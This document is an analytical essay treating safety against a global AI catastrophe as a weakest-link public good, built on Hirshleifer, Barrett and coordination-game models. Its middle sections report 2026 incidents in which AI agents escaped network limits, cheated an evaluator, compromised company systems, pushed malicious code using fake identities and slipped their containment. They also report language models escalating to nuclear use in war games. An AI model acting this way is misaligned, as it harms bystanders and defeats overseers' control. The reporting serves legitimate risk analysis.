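# Safety Against Global AI Catastrophe as a Weakest-Link Public Good

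## Loss of control over military AI, and when it harms every state

Safety against a global AI catastrophe means a low chance that some AI system escapes human control and harms people in every country. Armed forces affect that chance because they are putting AI into weapons, intelligence analysis and the advice that commanders receive. If a failure in any one state's military AI could harm all states, the least careful state may set the risk for everyone. A country with thorough testing and strict human checks would still be exposed to the mistakes of a country with neither. Economists call a shared benefit a weakest-link good when its amount equals the smallest contribution.

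The weakest-link analysis applies to military AI only if one state's loss of control can harm every state. Military accidents are common, and nearly all of them hurt only people nearby. Whether a loss of control could harm everyone depends on the machines and procedures involved, and this has to be settled before the economic analysis can be applied.

### The terms

*Loss of control* happens when an AI system acts outside the direction of the people responsible for it and they cannot readily stop or correct it. An example is a patrol drone that keeps searching the far side of a border after its operators have ordered it home, and whose override does not work. The definition requires both conditions. If an officer picks the wrong target and the drone hits it, control has not been lost, because the drone followed direction. Control has also not been lost if the drone strays but one command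 brings it back. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, uses nearly the same definition in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), where loss of control means that humans cannot reliably "direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system.

A *fielding state* puts military AI systems into operational use, as when an air force's crews rely on AI to sort radar tracks during a conflict. A laboratory prototype does not count. A state's *safety level* is how much it does to prevent loss of control, through testing, containment, human checks and slower fielding. A state that tests a targeting system for six months and requires an officer to approve each strike has a higher safety level than one that tests for a week and lets the software fire without that approval. Using a single level is a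 simplification, since a state can test its systems well but contain them badly.

A *global public good* benefits all countries. Nobody can shut a country out of it, and one country's use leaves just as much for the rest. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, give as examples a stable climate, the eradication of a disease and a low risk of world-scale war. They contrast these with satellite networks, whose owners can exclude outsiders, and ocean fish stocks, which are open to all but run down with use. Different parts of AI safety fall into different categories. A government can keep its test methods and containment software secret, so they are public only if it shares them. But no government could withhold the absence of a global catastrophe from its neighbours. The public good at issue here is that absence, and each state's safety level contributes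 to it.

*Free riding* is contributing little because one benefits from what others contribute. Blomquist and colleagues expect it in AI safety because whoever takes precautions bears the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit. For example, two states can each run a testing programme that costs its owner 3 units and is worth 2 units to each state. If both run one, each gets 4 and pays 3, a gain of 1. If only one does, it gets 2 and pays 3, a loss of 1, while the other gains 2 without paying. Each state therefore does better by not testing, whatever the other does, so neither tests and both end up at zero.

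That outcome is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that no party gains by changing only its own choice. Such an outcome can still be bad for everyone, as it is here. The example assumes that two programmes give twice the protection of one. If protection were only as good as the worse of the two programmes, the numbers would be different.

### Who pays for a failure

In October 2007 a computer-controlled anti-aircraft gun malfunctioned during a South African army exercise and killed nine soldiers. The army that owned the gun bore the loss. It had reason to find the fault even without a treaty, because the next victims would also have been its own people. An army has the same incentive to fix a drone that attacks the troops who launched it, or a logistics system that sends ammunition to the wrong depot.

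Other failures harm a different state from the one operating the system. In 2003 American Patriot batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew. As an ally, Britain had the standing to complain directly to Washington. Many possible AI failures would likewise harm only one other state. They raise questions of liability, but the states involved can in principle settle those between themselves.

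A useful test of whether a loss of control over military AI harms every state is whether it would harm one that fields no AI and takes no side in the conflict. If it would, the state whose system failed bears only part of the damage, so its own interest in prevention reflects only that part.

A state may guard against one kind of failure better than the other. Checking that a drone can tell friend from foe benefits the army that does it. Cutting a powerful model off from the internet, or adding ten minutes of human checking to a missile warning, mostly guards against events that would hurt everyone. A military could therefore plausibly have an excellent record on the first kind of failure and a poor safety level on the second, though no study cited here tests this. If so, a good accident record would reveal little about the risk that military poses to other countries.

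### Three ways one state's failure could reach everyone

Nuclear escalation is the route with a recorded near miss. A state might use software to combine satellite and radar data into a warning of attack, or to advise its leaders on a response. For a fault to cause global harm, the software must report an attack that is not happening or recommend a response far harsher than the facts justify. The people on duty must accept the output, perhaps because they trust it or have only minutes to check it. The state must then launch, or prepare so visibly that its adversary launches. The other side must retaliate, and the exchange must grow until fallout, climate effects and the collapse of trade reach countries that had no part in it.

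On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false and told his superiors it was a malfunction. The sensors had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missile launches. Ordinary safeguards can stop a false alarm from leading to war: a second sensor that works on a different principle, an officer with the time and authority to reject the warning, a telephone line to the other capital, and forces that can survive a first strike, so that leaders can wait. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the agreement leaves open what software may tell the people making that decision.

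If a president reads a mistaken recommendation and follows it, people directed every step, so calling that loss of control is a stretch. The term fits better when a warning arrives so fast, or passes through so many automated stages, that no one can realistically correct it. Advice systems fall somewhere between these cases, but leaving them out of an account of global risk to keep the definition tidy would omit the oldest danger on the list.

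Cyber operations are another route. A state releases an AI agent, meaning a system that pursues a task over many steps without supervision, against an enemy network. The agent gets into machines that were not on the target list because they run the same software or accept the same stolen passwords. It keeps running after its controllers lose contact or want it to stop. To cause a global catastrophe, it then has to damage ports, hospitals, power grids or payment systems in many countries faster than defenders can repair them. The obstacles are limits on the agent's reach that are enforced from outside the agent, a built-in expiry date, a working shutdown signal, and the usual defensive work of patching and separating networks.

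Something similar has already happened without AI. In June 2017 Russian military intelligence attacked Ukraine with NotPetya, malicious code hidden in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It spread to companies around the world, including the shipping line Maersk, and the White House later put the damage at about $10 billion. The damage was large and fell on many countries, but it was far from catastrophic for all of them. A runaway cyber agent would have to do much worse to pass the bystander test, most plausibly by taking down several kinds of infrastructure at once. In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025) point out that critical systems in energy, transport, finance and communications increasingly rely on AI components, so failures could cascade between sectors, but they do not estimate how likely that is.

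The remaining route is the escape of a highly capable model. A military laboratory or its contractor trains a model that can find and exploit software flaws and work unsupervised for long periods. The model pursues a goal at odds with what its makers intended, and it exploits a gap in its containment without its monitors noticing. It then has to gain enough computing power, money or accounts outside that switching off the original would not stop it, and go on to do harm on a vast scale. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, names three conditions for loss of control: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that permits it. This route fails if any one of them is missing, or if the model cannot sustain itself once outside. A state could cause such an escape during training, before it had fielded anything.

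### What armed forces use, and how language models play at war

Public information about military AI is mostly about purchases. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense announced contracts of up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and in December 2025 it opened a platform called GenAI.mil that gave its staff access to Google's Gemini. NATO bought Palantir's Maven Smart System in spring 2025 to combine intelligence and support targeting. Ukrainian units fly drones with onboard software that keeps tracking a target on the final approach after jamming has cut the radio link. These examples show general-purpose language models, from the same families that civilians use, entering military work alongside narrow software built for one job. None of the announcements put AI in charge of a nuclear weapon.

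In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues simulated a world of eight nations to study how such models would behave in a crisis. A single language model played all eight nations for fourteen turns, choosing from a fixed list of actions that ran from diplomatic visits to nuclear attack. The researchers scored each choice for how far it escalated the conflict. They tested five models from three starting points: a calm world, an invasion and a cyberattack. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons.

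In February 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London published a harsher version. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear-armed leaders against each other in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95% of the games, but all-out strategic attack was rare. No model chose to give way, though some reduced the level of violence.

These results are alarming, but they come from games. The designers wrote the options, no lives were at stake, and a model may respond to a contest labelled as a crisis much as a player responds to a board game. No officer was there to reject the advice. The studies do support a narrower worry, that a decision aid built on such a model might lean towards escalation just when its users have the least time to notice. This matters for the nuclear route only where a state gives a model such a role.

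### Loss of control in tests and training, 2026

The second International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chaired, was published in February 2026. It concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities for the most serious loss-of-control scenarios but were improving in the relevant areas, and it noted that experts disagreed widely about how likely such scenarios are. Several incidents in the following months have added evidence, all of it from civilian testing and training.

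While OpenAI was training and testing AI agents on hacking tasks from May to July 2026, the agents got around the limits on their network access and passed messages between runs that were meant to stay separate. They also cheated an evaluator and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. The UN panel's brief on the episode, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, but it notes that AI failures can cross national borders and that no single country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. The panel's annual reports cover only the non-military domain, so applying its findings to armed forces is an inference.

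The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, had its own incident that July during a routine test of hacking skill, in which agents tried to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Staff ran the challenge 122 times on seven models, with internet access on and the developers' cyber filters off, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five.

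In the worst case, the agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. AISI staff noticed odd traffic on 28 July and shut everything down within an hour of the alert. They found no resulting real-world harm.

This was not an escape, because UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. In some runs, a faulty prompt also implied that the task had no solution within its scope. UK AISI says it saw few events, under very specific conditions, and cannot tell how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere. Its October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), is more troubling than the numbers because it traces part of the problem to alignment, meaning whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits people set.

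The accompanying technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), replayed the evaluation in simulation. In its written reasoning, the model often treated the people under attack as part of the simulation, for reasons the investigators judged invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The investigators found similar results in models from other companies. For a military user, this implies that a model's correct answer about the limits of its mission is weak evidence that it will keep to them.

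Developers can also be slow to learn what their own systems have done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during evaluations. The evaluators had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. One incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed it, and staff found it only in August. They then widened the search to some 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A defence ministry might well classify the results of such a search, and would have nothing to report if it never ran one.

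OpenAI's pause in the autumn came from an actual containment failure. According to *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), by the Indian news agency IANS, an agent in a training run on 20 September was supposed to work from an offline copy of the web. It found a gap in the filtering of domain names, reached the live internet and used a public chatbot. The consequences were trivial, but OpenAI wrote, "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet." It stopped the run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, counted it as the company's second halt in three months. The pause ended on 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI described layered defences: sandboxed environments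 during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when its own staff use a model, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release.

The AISI incident happened in testing and the OpenAI one in research. Neither involved a military system or a state fielding one, and people quickly regained control in both cases. The incidents show that early steps on the cyber and escape routes to global harm have occurred in practice. Agents acted outside their remit, and an agent found a gap in containment before its owners did. The later steps, in which every attempt to stop the system fails and the damage spreads worldwide, have not occurred.

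### How much of military AI this covers

A sceptic can fairly say that most of the AI systems armies field today could not cause a global catastrophe. Software that spots tanks in drone footage cannot copy itself to another computer, and a guided munition is destroyed when it explodes. When such systems fail, the harm stays local. Even in cyberspace, where borders matter little, incidents seldom spread widely. Zeng and colleagues cite figures from the EU's cybersecurity agency showing that 322 of the 11,079 incidents recorded from July 2023 to June 2024, about 3%, were cross-border attacks affecting several member states. These incidents were mostly ordinary attacks by people, so the figures are only a rough guide to what an AI agent might do, but they do not support the idea that any failure anywhere soon harms every country. Zeng and colleagues also write that no nation can remain unaffected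 by AI's risks, but the risks they list include deepfakes and cybercrime, which harm countries very unequally.

The claim therefore covers only some military AI, present and future. This includes systems that feed nuclear warning and decisions, autonomous cyber agents loose in software used worldwide, and models capable enough to survive outside their makers' control. The subset is not negligible, because armed forces are buying general-purpose models from the same companies whose models misbehaved in the 2026 tests, and a unit that wants them for offensive hacking has the same reason as AISI to switch off the cyber filters. This is an inference from the purchases and the test conditions, and no published account shows a military switching them off. Rivalry may also push states to field such systems before they finish testing them.

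Narrowness alone also gives little protection. The Soviet warning system of 1983 did one job and had nothing like general intelligence, yet its error could have harmed every country because the system informed decisions about nuclear launch. A far more capable model that drafts leave requests on a closed network poses much less global risk. The share of military AI that is narrow is therefore a poor guide to how much of it could harm everyone.

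## Ways in which separate efforts add up to a public good

The earlier example of two states deciding whether to test their AI assumed that protection adds up, so that two testing programmes protect everyone twice as well as one. Economists long made the same assumption about public goods in general. They treated the amount everyone enjoys as the sum of individual contributions, so a unit from one contributor could always replace a unit from another. In 1983 the American economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that contributions can also combine in other ways. He called the rule that turns separate contributions into a shared amount the social composition function. Other economists call it a technology of supply, and the plainest name is *aggregation rule*.

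### The lowest dyke in Anarchia

Hirshleifer imagined a flat, circular island called Anarchia, which has no government. Each citizen owns a wedge of land from the centre to the shore and decides alone how high a dyke to build on their stretch of coast. In a storm, the sea comes over the lowest dyke and floods the whole island, so a farmer behind a four-metre dyke loses the same harvest as a neighbour who stopped at one metre. Protection from flooding is a public good, and its amount equals the height of the lowest dyke.

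Anarchia has no inner walls, so water that enters anywhere reaches everywhere. Each citizen builds only on their own coast, so nobody can make up for a careless neighbour. If either condition failed, Anarchia's protection from flooding would no longer depend only on its lowest dyke.

Hirshleifer, who had written about disasters for the RAND Corporation in the 1960s, thought the island helped explain why people caught in a disaster are often unusually unselfish. When a group's survival may depend on every member doing their duty, nobody can count on someone else to cover for them.

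### Three rules applied to the same contributions

Suppose three states contribute 2, 5 and 8 units of effort to a shared benefit. Let xᵢ be state i's contribution and X the amount of the benefit that each state receives.

A *summation good* follows the traditional formula, X = Σxᵢ, so the three states receive 2 + 5 + 8 = 15. Cuts in greenhouse gas emissions work like this because the atmosphere responds to the total. A *weakest-link good* follows X = min xᵢ, so the states receive 2, the smallest contribution. A *best-shot good* follows X = max xᵢ, so they receive 8, the largest. Hirshleifer illustrated the best-shot case with a ring of batteries around a city, all firing at one incoming missile. The city survives if the most accurate battery hits, even if all the others miss.

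The useful comparison between the three totals is what happens when one state adds a unit. The totals themselves are on different scales, so 15 does not mean more protection than 8.

| Aggregation rule | Contributions 2, 5, 8 | Smallest rises: 3, 5, 8 | Largest rises: 2, 5, 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | 15 | 16 | 16 |
| Weakest link | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Best shot | 8 | 8 | 9 |

Under summation, an extra unit adds the same amount whichever state contributes it. Under the weakest-link rule, an extra unit from the state already contributing 8 adds nothing, and the same is true under best shot of an extra unit from the state contributing 2. The value of a government's spending on safety at home therefore depends on which rule holds.

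Hirshleifer's 1983 article illustrated the weakest-link rule with an incorrect diagram of two citizens' preferences, in which lines joined the combinations of dyke heights that a citizen finds equally good. If citizen A has the lower dyke, raising B's dyke further is worth nothing to A, so A's lines must run exactly parallel to the axis for B's height. In *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1985), Hirshleifer admitted the error and printed a corrected diagram. He added that the original would have been more nearly correct for rules between summation and weakest link.

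### Rules between the extremes

For those in-between cases, Hirshleifer proposed ranking the contributions from smallest to largest and giving each a weight, so that the level of the public good is X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. If every weight is 1, this is summation. If the first weight is 1 and the rest are 0, this is the weakest link. With weights of 1, ½ and ¼, contributions of 2, 5 and 8 give 2 + 2.5 + 2 = 6.5. One more unit from the smallest contributor raises that to 7.5, while one more from the largest raises it only to 6.75.

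Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, argued that the strict forms are uncommon among the problems countries face. They worked instead with the *weaker-link good*, an idea they credited to Richard Cornes (1993), in which the smallest contribution counts most but the others still count. In one of their numerical examples, two identical countries each get a benefit worth 2, before costs, when one contributes 1 unit and the other nothing. A further unit from the country that gave nothing raises the benefit to 4, while a further unit from the country already contributing raises it only to 3. Under the strict weakest-link rule, a second unit from the same country would add nothing.

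If the island's ground is uneven, Arce and Sandler noted, a higher dyke on one stretch may do some good by itself. Their other examples of goods where the smallest effort counts most but additional effort elsewhere still helps include the control of crop pests, the enforcement of treaties against smuggling, and protection against computer viruses on a network. Each user's precautions stop some infections, even though the least protected user lets in the most. The virus case resembles the cyber route to a global AI catastrophe. They also described the better-shot good, where the largest effort counts most but the second largest is still useful. Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin each developed a polio vaccine, and the world gained from having both.

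A single formula can span the whole range. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, used one that economists call the CES function, short for constant elasticity of substitution:

X = (β₁x₁^ρ + β₂x₂^ρ + … + βₙxₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Each β is a fixed weight on one party's contribution, and ρ (rho) sets how easily one party's effort can replace another's. When ρ and every weight equal 1, the formula gives the sum of the contributions. Values of ρ below 1 give weaker-link goods, and the result approaches the smallest contribution as ρ falls toward negative infinity. Values above 1 give better-shot goods, and the result approaches the largest contribution as ρ rises toward infinity.

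Giving each of the three states a weight of one-third keeps the result on the same scale as the contributions. For contributions of 2, 5 and 8, the formula then gives 5 (the average) when ρ is 1, about 3.6 when ρ is −1, and about 2.2 when ρ is −10. At ρ = −1, raising the smallest contribution from 2 to 3 lifts the result to about 4.6, while raising the largest from 8 to 9 lifts it only to about 3.7. In the limiting weakest-link case the weights no longer matter, so a low contribution from a small country limits the total as much as the same contribution from a superpower.

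These formulas give different results when a state does nothing. Suppose the contributions are 0, 5 and 8. Hirshleifer's weighted formula, with the weights used above, gives 4.5. Arce and Sandler's definition likewise allows one country's effort to do some good when the other makes none. But when ρ is below zero, Cornes and Hartley set X to 0, so the other states' contributions produce nothing. "Weaker link" therefore covers both cases where careful states still benefit from their care and cases where one wholly careless state leaves them with no benefit. The right version for military AI depends on how failures spread and what can stop them, which can't be learned from a formula.

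### Barrett's five classes

Hirshleifer's rules describe how separate contributions determine the amount of a public good. Scott Barrett, an economist who studies treaties, asked what each kind of good requires of governments. His chapter in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) distinguishes goods that one country or a small group can supply (a particle collider), goods that need every country (disease eradication) and goods that depend on the combined total (climate change mitigation). His 2007 book *Why Cooperate?* divides global public goods into five classes.

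Barrett calls best-shot goods *single best efforts*. One of his examples is deflecting an asteroid on course to hit the Earth, where one working missile system would save everybody. Countries often have enough incentive to provide such goods without cooperating. In the 2006 chapter, Barrett reasoned that if the country with the most to gain would benefit by more than the whole cost, it will probably pay for the project alone. He put the polio vaccine in this category, with the United States gaining the most. But if a project costs 10 and the benefits to three countries are 8, 5 and 3, no country will pay alone, and they have to share the cost, as European governments did for the physics laboratory CERN.

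Polio eradication is a *weakest-link* public good. It requires every country to stop transmission, because the virus can spread again from the last country that has it. The Task Force suggested that eradicating smallpox may have been possible only because of a break in Sudan's civil war, a conflict in which the World Health Organization had no authority to intervene.

*Aggregate efforts* are summation goods such as a stable climate and an intact ozone layer. In a review of *Why Cooperate?*, the philosopher Jonathan Anomaly (2009) observed that climate efforts can succeed without Monaco and Montenegro because they emit too little to affect the climate much, whereas a polio eradication campaign cannot leave out even a small country.

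The other two classes have no counterpart in Hirshleifer's formulas. *Mutual restraint* covers things countries should not do, such as using nuclear weapons, testing them or helping them spread. *Coordination* covers cases where countries mainly need to do the same thing, such as adopting a common standard for measuring time. Once everyone has adopted a standard, hardly anyone gains by leaving it.

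Anomaly thought Barrett overextended the framework by treating a ban on human cloning as a global public good, since people disagree about whether such a ban is a benefit. Anomaly's test was whether everyone can recognise the outcome as good, whatever their moral views. Avoiding a catastrophe in every country easily passes that test, but particular precautions may not. For example, a government can agree that a runaway agent would be terrible and still regard a ban on autonomous cyber units as a loss, because it believes its own unit keeps it safe.

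### Supplying an effort or keeping a restraint

Avoiding an AI catastrophe could belong in Barrett's second class or his fourth. Vaccination campaigns require governments to act, while the non-use of nuclear weapons requires them to refrain, and military AI calls for both. Testing a cyber agent, building containment that works and staffing a second check on missile warnings all take money and skilled people. Keeping a model out of the nuclear warning chain, or waiting another year before fielding it, is restraint. The safety level defined at the start covers both testing and slower fielding, so it already combines action and restraint.

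A single nuclear attack would end the record of non-use no matter how many governments had held back, just as a single reservoir of polio prevents eradication. The two cases differ in how to interpret a low contribution and how to respond to it. Barrett did not apply this distinction to military AI, so the next steps are inferences from his classes of public goods.

For military AI, the minimum in the formula X = min xᵢ has to run only over states that field it, plus any state training a model that could escape, and xᵢ has to measure how safely each state behaves. Spending is at best a rough guide to that. If xᵢ measured effort spent on AI safety, a country with no military AI, such as Iceland, would contribute zero, and the formula would put the whole world's protection at zero, even though Iceland endangers nobody by lacking an AI test range. If xᵢ measured restraint, Iceland's contribution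 would be complete. Disease eradication doesn't have this problem, because every country has people who can catch the disease.

Failures of effort and failures of restraint also tend to need different remedies. A state that falls short on effort may lack engineers or money, which other states can provide, as they did for smallpox. A state that breaks a restraint usually could have kept it but wanted something it could gain by breaking it. Better testing software will not change what that state wants. The state may need assurance that its rivals are holding back too, or a reason to fear the consequences of breaking the restraint.

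Threats to respond in kind also work differently under the weakest-link rule. A country that resumes nuclear testing can expect its rivals to do the same, which helps deter every country from testing. Threatening to lower one's own AI safety is a poor deterrent. If safety levels stand at 2, 5 and 8, the state at 8 can drop to 5 without affecting the state at 2. If it drops to 1, it endangers itself along with everyone else. Barrett argued in a 2006 chapter that a punishment works only if it is severe enough to deter and if the countries imposing it are better off carrying it out than not. Lowering one's own safety is either too mild to deter or too harmful to oneself to be worth carrying out, unless faster, less careful deployment also gives a military edge.

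The minimum formula can probably describe both kinds of precaution, but which remedy could work seems to depend on why the lowest level is low. The formula treats a state at level 2 because it has no testing centre the same as a state at level 2 because it wants to deploy its systems first.

### The rules applied to AI

Writing on AI as a collective problem addressed races before aggregation rules. Robert de Neufville and Seth Baum reviewed that scattered literature in 2021. According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary, *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, they distinguished situations in which each party's interest conflicts with the common interest, such as a hostile AI race, from those in which the interests align, such as agreeing on shared platforms. They also asked whether a good outcome depends on one actor or on some combination of actors, which is the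 question behind Hirshleifer's rules. They covered near-term races to build military applications and later races towards far more general AI, and acknowledged that a race may bring useful technology sooner. In his own summary under the same title, de Neufville (2021) called the literature young and said much work remained on designing ways to govern specific problems.

The public-good label reached a wider audience in September 2024, when the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, met in Venice for three days. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) lists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao among the participants, along with governance specialists such as Xue Lan of Tsinghua University. Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, compared the meeting to the 1955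 manifesto in which Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell warned about nuclear weapons. IDAIS's statement from the meeting, *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), urged states to prepare for emergencies, set up a framework for developers to assure others that their systems are safe, and support independent research on verification.

These proposals would fall under different aggregation rules, though the signatories did not sort them that way. Research on verification is close to a best-shot good, since once one team finds a method that works, others can use it. Emergency preparedness is nearer to a weakest-link good wherever an accident could start in the least prepared country. A state could therefore contribute a great deal to AI safety by funding research while its own armed forces remained the weakest link.

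In March 2025, Blomquist and colleagues matched parts of AI safety to all three rules. They placed the joint development of standards for assessing safety under aggregate effort, on the model of the campaign against ozone-depleting chemicals. They placed breakthroughs such as formal verification (mathematical proof that software meets its specification) under single best shot. They placed basic safety capabilities and monitoring in every jurisdiction that develops or deploys AI under weakest link, because unsafe development in any one place could create risks for all. They compared this weakest-link case to disease surveillance.

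Blomquist and colleagues argued by analogy, in about a paragraph for each rule, and some of the boundaries between the rules are doubtful. They warned that developers might move to countries with looser rules, and listed this under aggregate effort. But if developers can move freely, the loosest country's rules determine how much protection everyone gets, which is the weakest-link pattern. They also suggested that great powers might supply some safety alone because they gain enough from it. That is plausible for research, but it cannot work for a true weakest-link good, because spending in Washington or Beijing cannot raise a minimum set somewhere else. They treated arms rivalry separately as a *prisoner's dilemma*, economists' name for the trap in the earlier example of two states that both decline to test. They did not ask how that dilemma changes when safety follows the weakest-link rule.

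The November 2025 report by Zeng and colleagues for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, describes a "barrel effect". The image, familiar in China, is of a barrel with uneven staves, which holds water only up to the shortest one. The same logic applies to Anarchia, except that there the water must be kept out. Zeng and colleagues draw lessons for governing AI from nuclear inspections, climate assessment, trade disputes and epidemic reporting. These are different kinds of problem in Barrett's classification, and a method that suits a summation good such as the climate may not suit a weakest-link one. The report's use of the barrel image is also not independent support for Blomquist and colleagues' use of the weakest link, because Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge co-led the World Internet Conference programme and is one of Blomquist's co-authors.

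No formal weakest-link model of military AI seems to have been published, though one could exist under another name in defence economics. Cornes and Hartley mention that Hal Varian applied the weakest-link rule to a related problem, the reliability of systems, in 2004. Formal work on AI consists mostly of race games. In a recent one, *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), two companies repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development. Safe work moves a company forward by 1 unit a round and unsafe work by 1.5, and unsafe work also has a higher payoff in every round whatever the rival does. Each company faces a private risk, so the game does not capture a failure that harms bystanders.

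An older model, published by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in 2016, comes closer to the weakest-link rule. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it. Each competitor picks a safety level between 0 and 1, and more safety means slower progress. The competitor with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the winner's safety level is the chance that everyone avoids disaster. If all competitors are equally capable, the least careful one wins, and the result is the same as X = min xᵢ. If they are not, the two rules can give different results. For example, a competitor with capability 0.9 and safety 0.6 beats one with capability 0.5 and safety 0.4, by 0.3 to 0.1. The chance of avoiding disaster is then 60%, where the weakest-link rule would give 40%. In the race model, only the safety of the first system to arrive matters. But armed forces use many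 systems at the same time, and a state that was never ahead could lose control of one of them.

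## What a state gains from safety when the lowest level counts

In the earlier example of two states with military AI, neither tested its systems, because the protection from each programme added up. Now suppose each programme still costs 3 units, but a failure in either state harms both. One programme alone then protects nobody, while two together are still worth 4 to each state. If both states test, each gains 4 − 3 = 1. If only one tests, it loses 3 and the other gets nothing. If neither tests, both end at zero. Each state now wants to test if the other does, but not otherwise.

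Economists call this a *coordination game*. It has several equilibria, some better for everyone than others, and the task is to reach a good one together. A state can no longer leave testing to the other, because neither programme is worth anything without the other. But each state must be confident enough that the other will test. A state that assigns probability q to the other testing expects a net gain of 4q − 3 from testing, so it tests only if q is above three-quarters.

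### Matching the lowest level

Safety comes in degrees, so a fuller example lets each state choose its level. Suppose there are two hypothetical fielding states, A and B. For each unit of global safety, A gains 10 and B gains 6, perhaps because A has more to lose in a catastrophe. Reaching a safety level s costs either state s², so each additional unit costs more than the last. Global safety is the lower of their two levels.

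Suppose B's safety level is 2 and A's is 4. A's precautions cost 16, but A gets only the protection of level 2. Dropping to 2 would save A 12 without reducing its protection. Dropping further to 1 would save another 3 but lose A 10 in benefits, because A would then have the lowest level and everyone's safety would fall with it. A therefore does best by matching B.

Each state matches the other's safety level only up to a point. At level s, raising safety slightly costs about 2s per unit. A gains 10 per unit, so it stops at 5 even if B goes to 20. B gains 6 per unit, so it stops at 3. These are the levels each state would choose if it alone determined the outcome, and its best choice is either that level or the other state's level, whichever is lower. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* derived this pattern for computer systems whose reliability depends on the least careful programmer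 or administrator.

Unequal levels can't be an equilibrium, since the state with the higher level is wasting money. A common level above 3 can't be one either, because B would cut back. Every common level from 0 to 3 is a Nash equilibrium. Cornes and Hartley proved more generally that, for any number of parties with the usual convex preferences, the equilibria are all the common levels from zero up to the lowest of the parties' preferred levels.

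| Common safety level | A's net gain | B's net gain | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| 2 | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| 3 | 21 | 9 | 30 |
| 4 | 24 | 8 | 32 |
| 5 | 25 | 5 | 30 |

Zero is also an equilibrium. If B does nothing, A's precautions add no safety, so A's best reply is to do nothing too. Both states would prefer level 3, but neither can reach it alone.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that countries may hold back on safety measures that slow their AI development, particularly if they think others are not taking comparable ones. That fits matching, but it fits military rivalry just as well, and rivalry changes what a state gains from safety.

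### How much free riding costs under each rule

A and B's combined net gain is highest at safety level 4, where it is 32. In the best equilibrium, at level 3, it is 30. That equilibrium therefore has a quarter less safety than the best level and about 6% less net gain.

Under summation, the same two states fall much further short of their best joint outcome. Each unit A supplies brings it 10 whatever B does, so A supplies 5. B likewise supplies 3, for a total of 8. But each unit is worth 16 to the pair, so each state should supply 8, for a total of 16. By supplying half the best amount, they get a net gain of 94 out of a possible 128, a loss of more than a quarter.

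Now suppose the two states have equal stakes, each gaining 8 per unit. Under the weakest-link rule, both prefer a level of 4, which is also best for the pair, so the best equilibrium loses nothing. Under summation, they still supply a total of 8, when the best total is 16.

Under summation, every unit of safety that A supplies also helps B, and A ignores that benefit when deciding how much to supply. Under the weakest-link rule, a unit that A adds beyond B's level does nothing for B, so A has no such benefit to ignore. When the two raise their levels together, each bears its own costs and gets its own benefits, and two equal states agree on where to stop. Under a pure weakest-link rule, a state gains nothing by leaving the cost to others, whereas *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the usual account of AI safety as a free-rider problem.

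Hirshleifer concluded in 1983 that underprovision is considerably milder under the weakest-link rule than under summation, and worse under the best-shot rule. The gap between the weakest-link rule and summation widens as the number of states grows. Ten equal states, each gaining 8 per unit, supply 40 in total under summation, when the best amount is 400. Under the weakest-link rule, the best equilibrium and the best level are both 4, however many equal states there are. Caparrós and Finus (2016) concluded in *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology* that an agreement adds nothing if countries are alike and settle on the best equilibrium.

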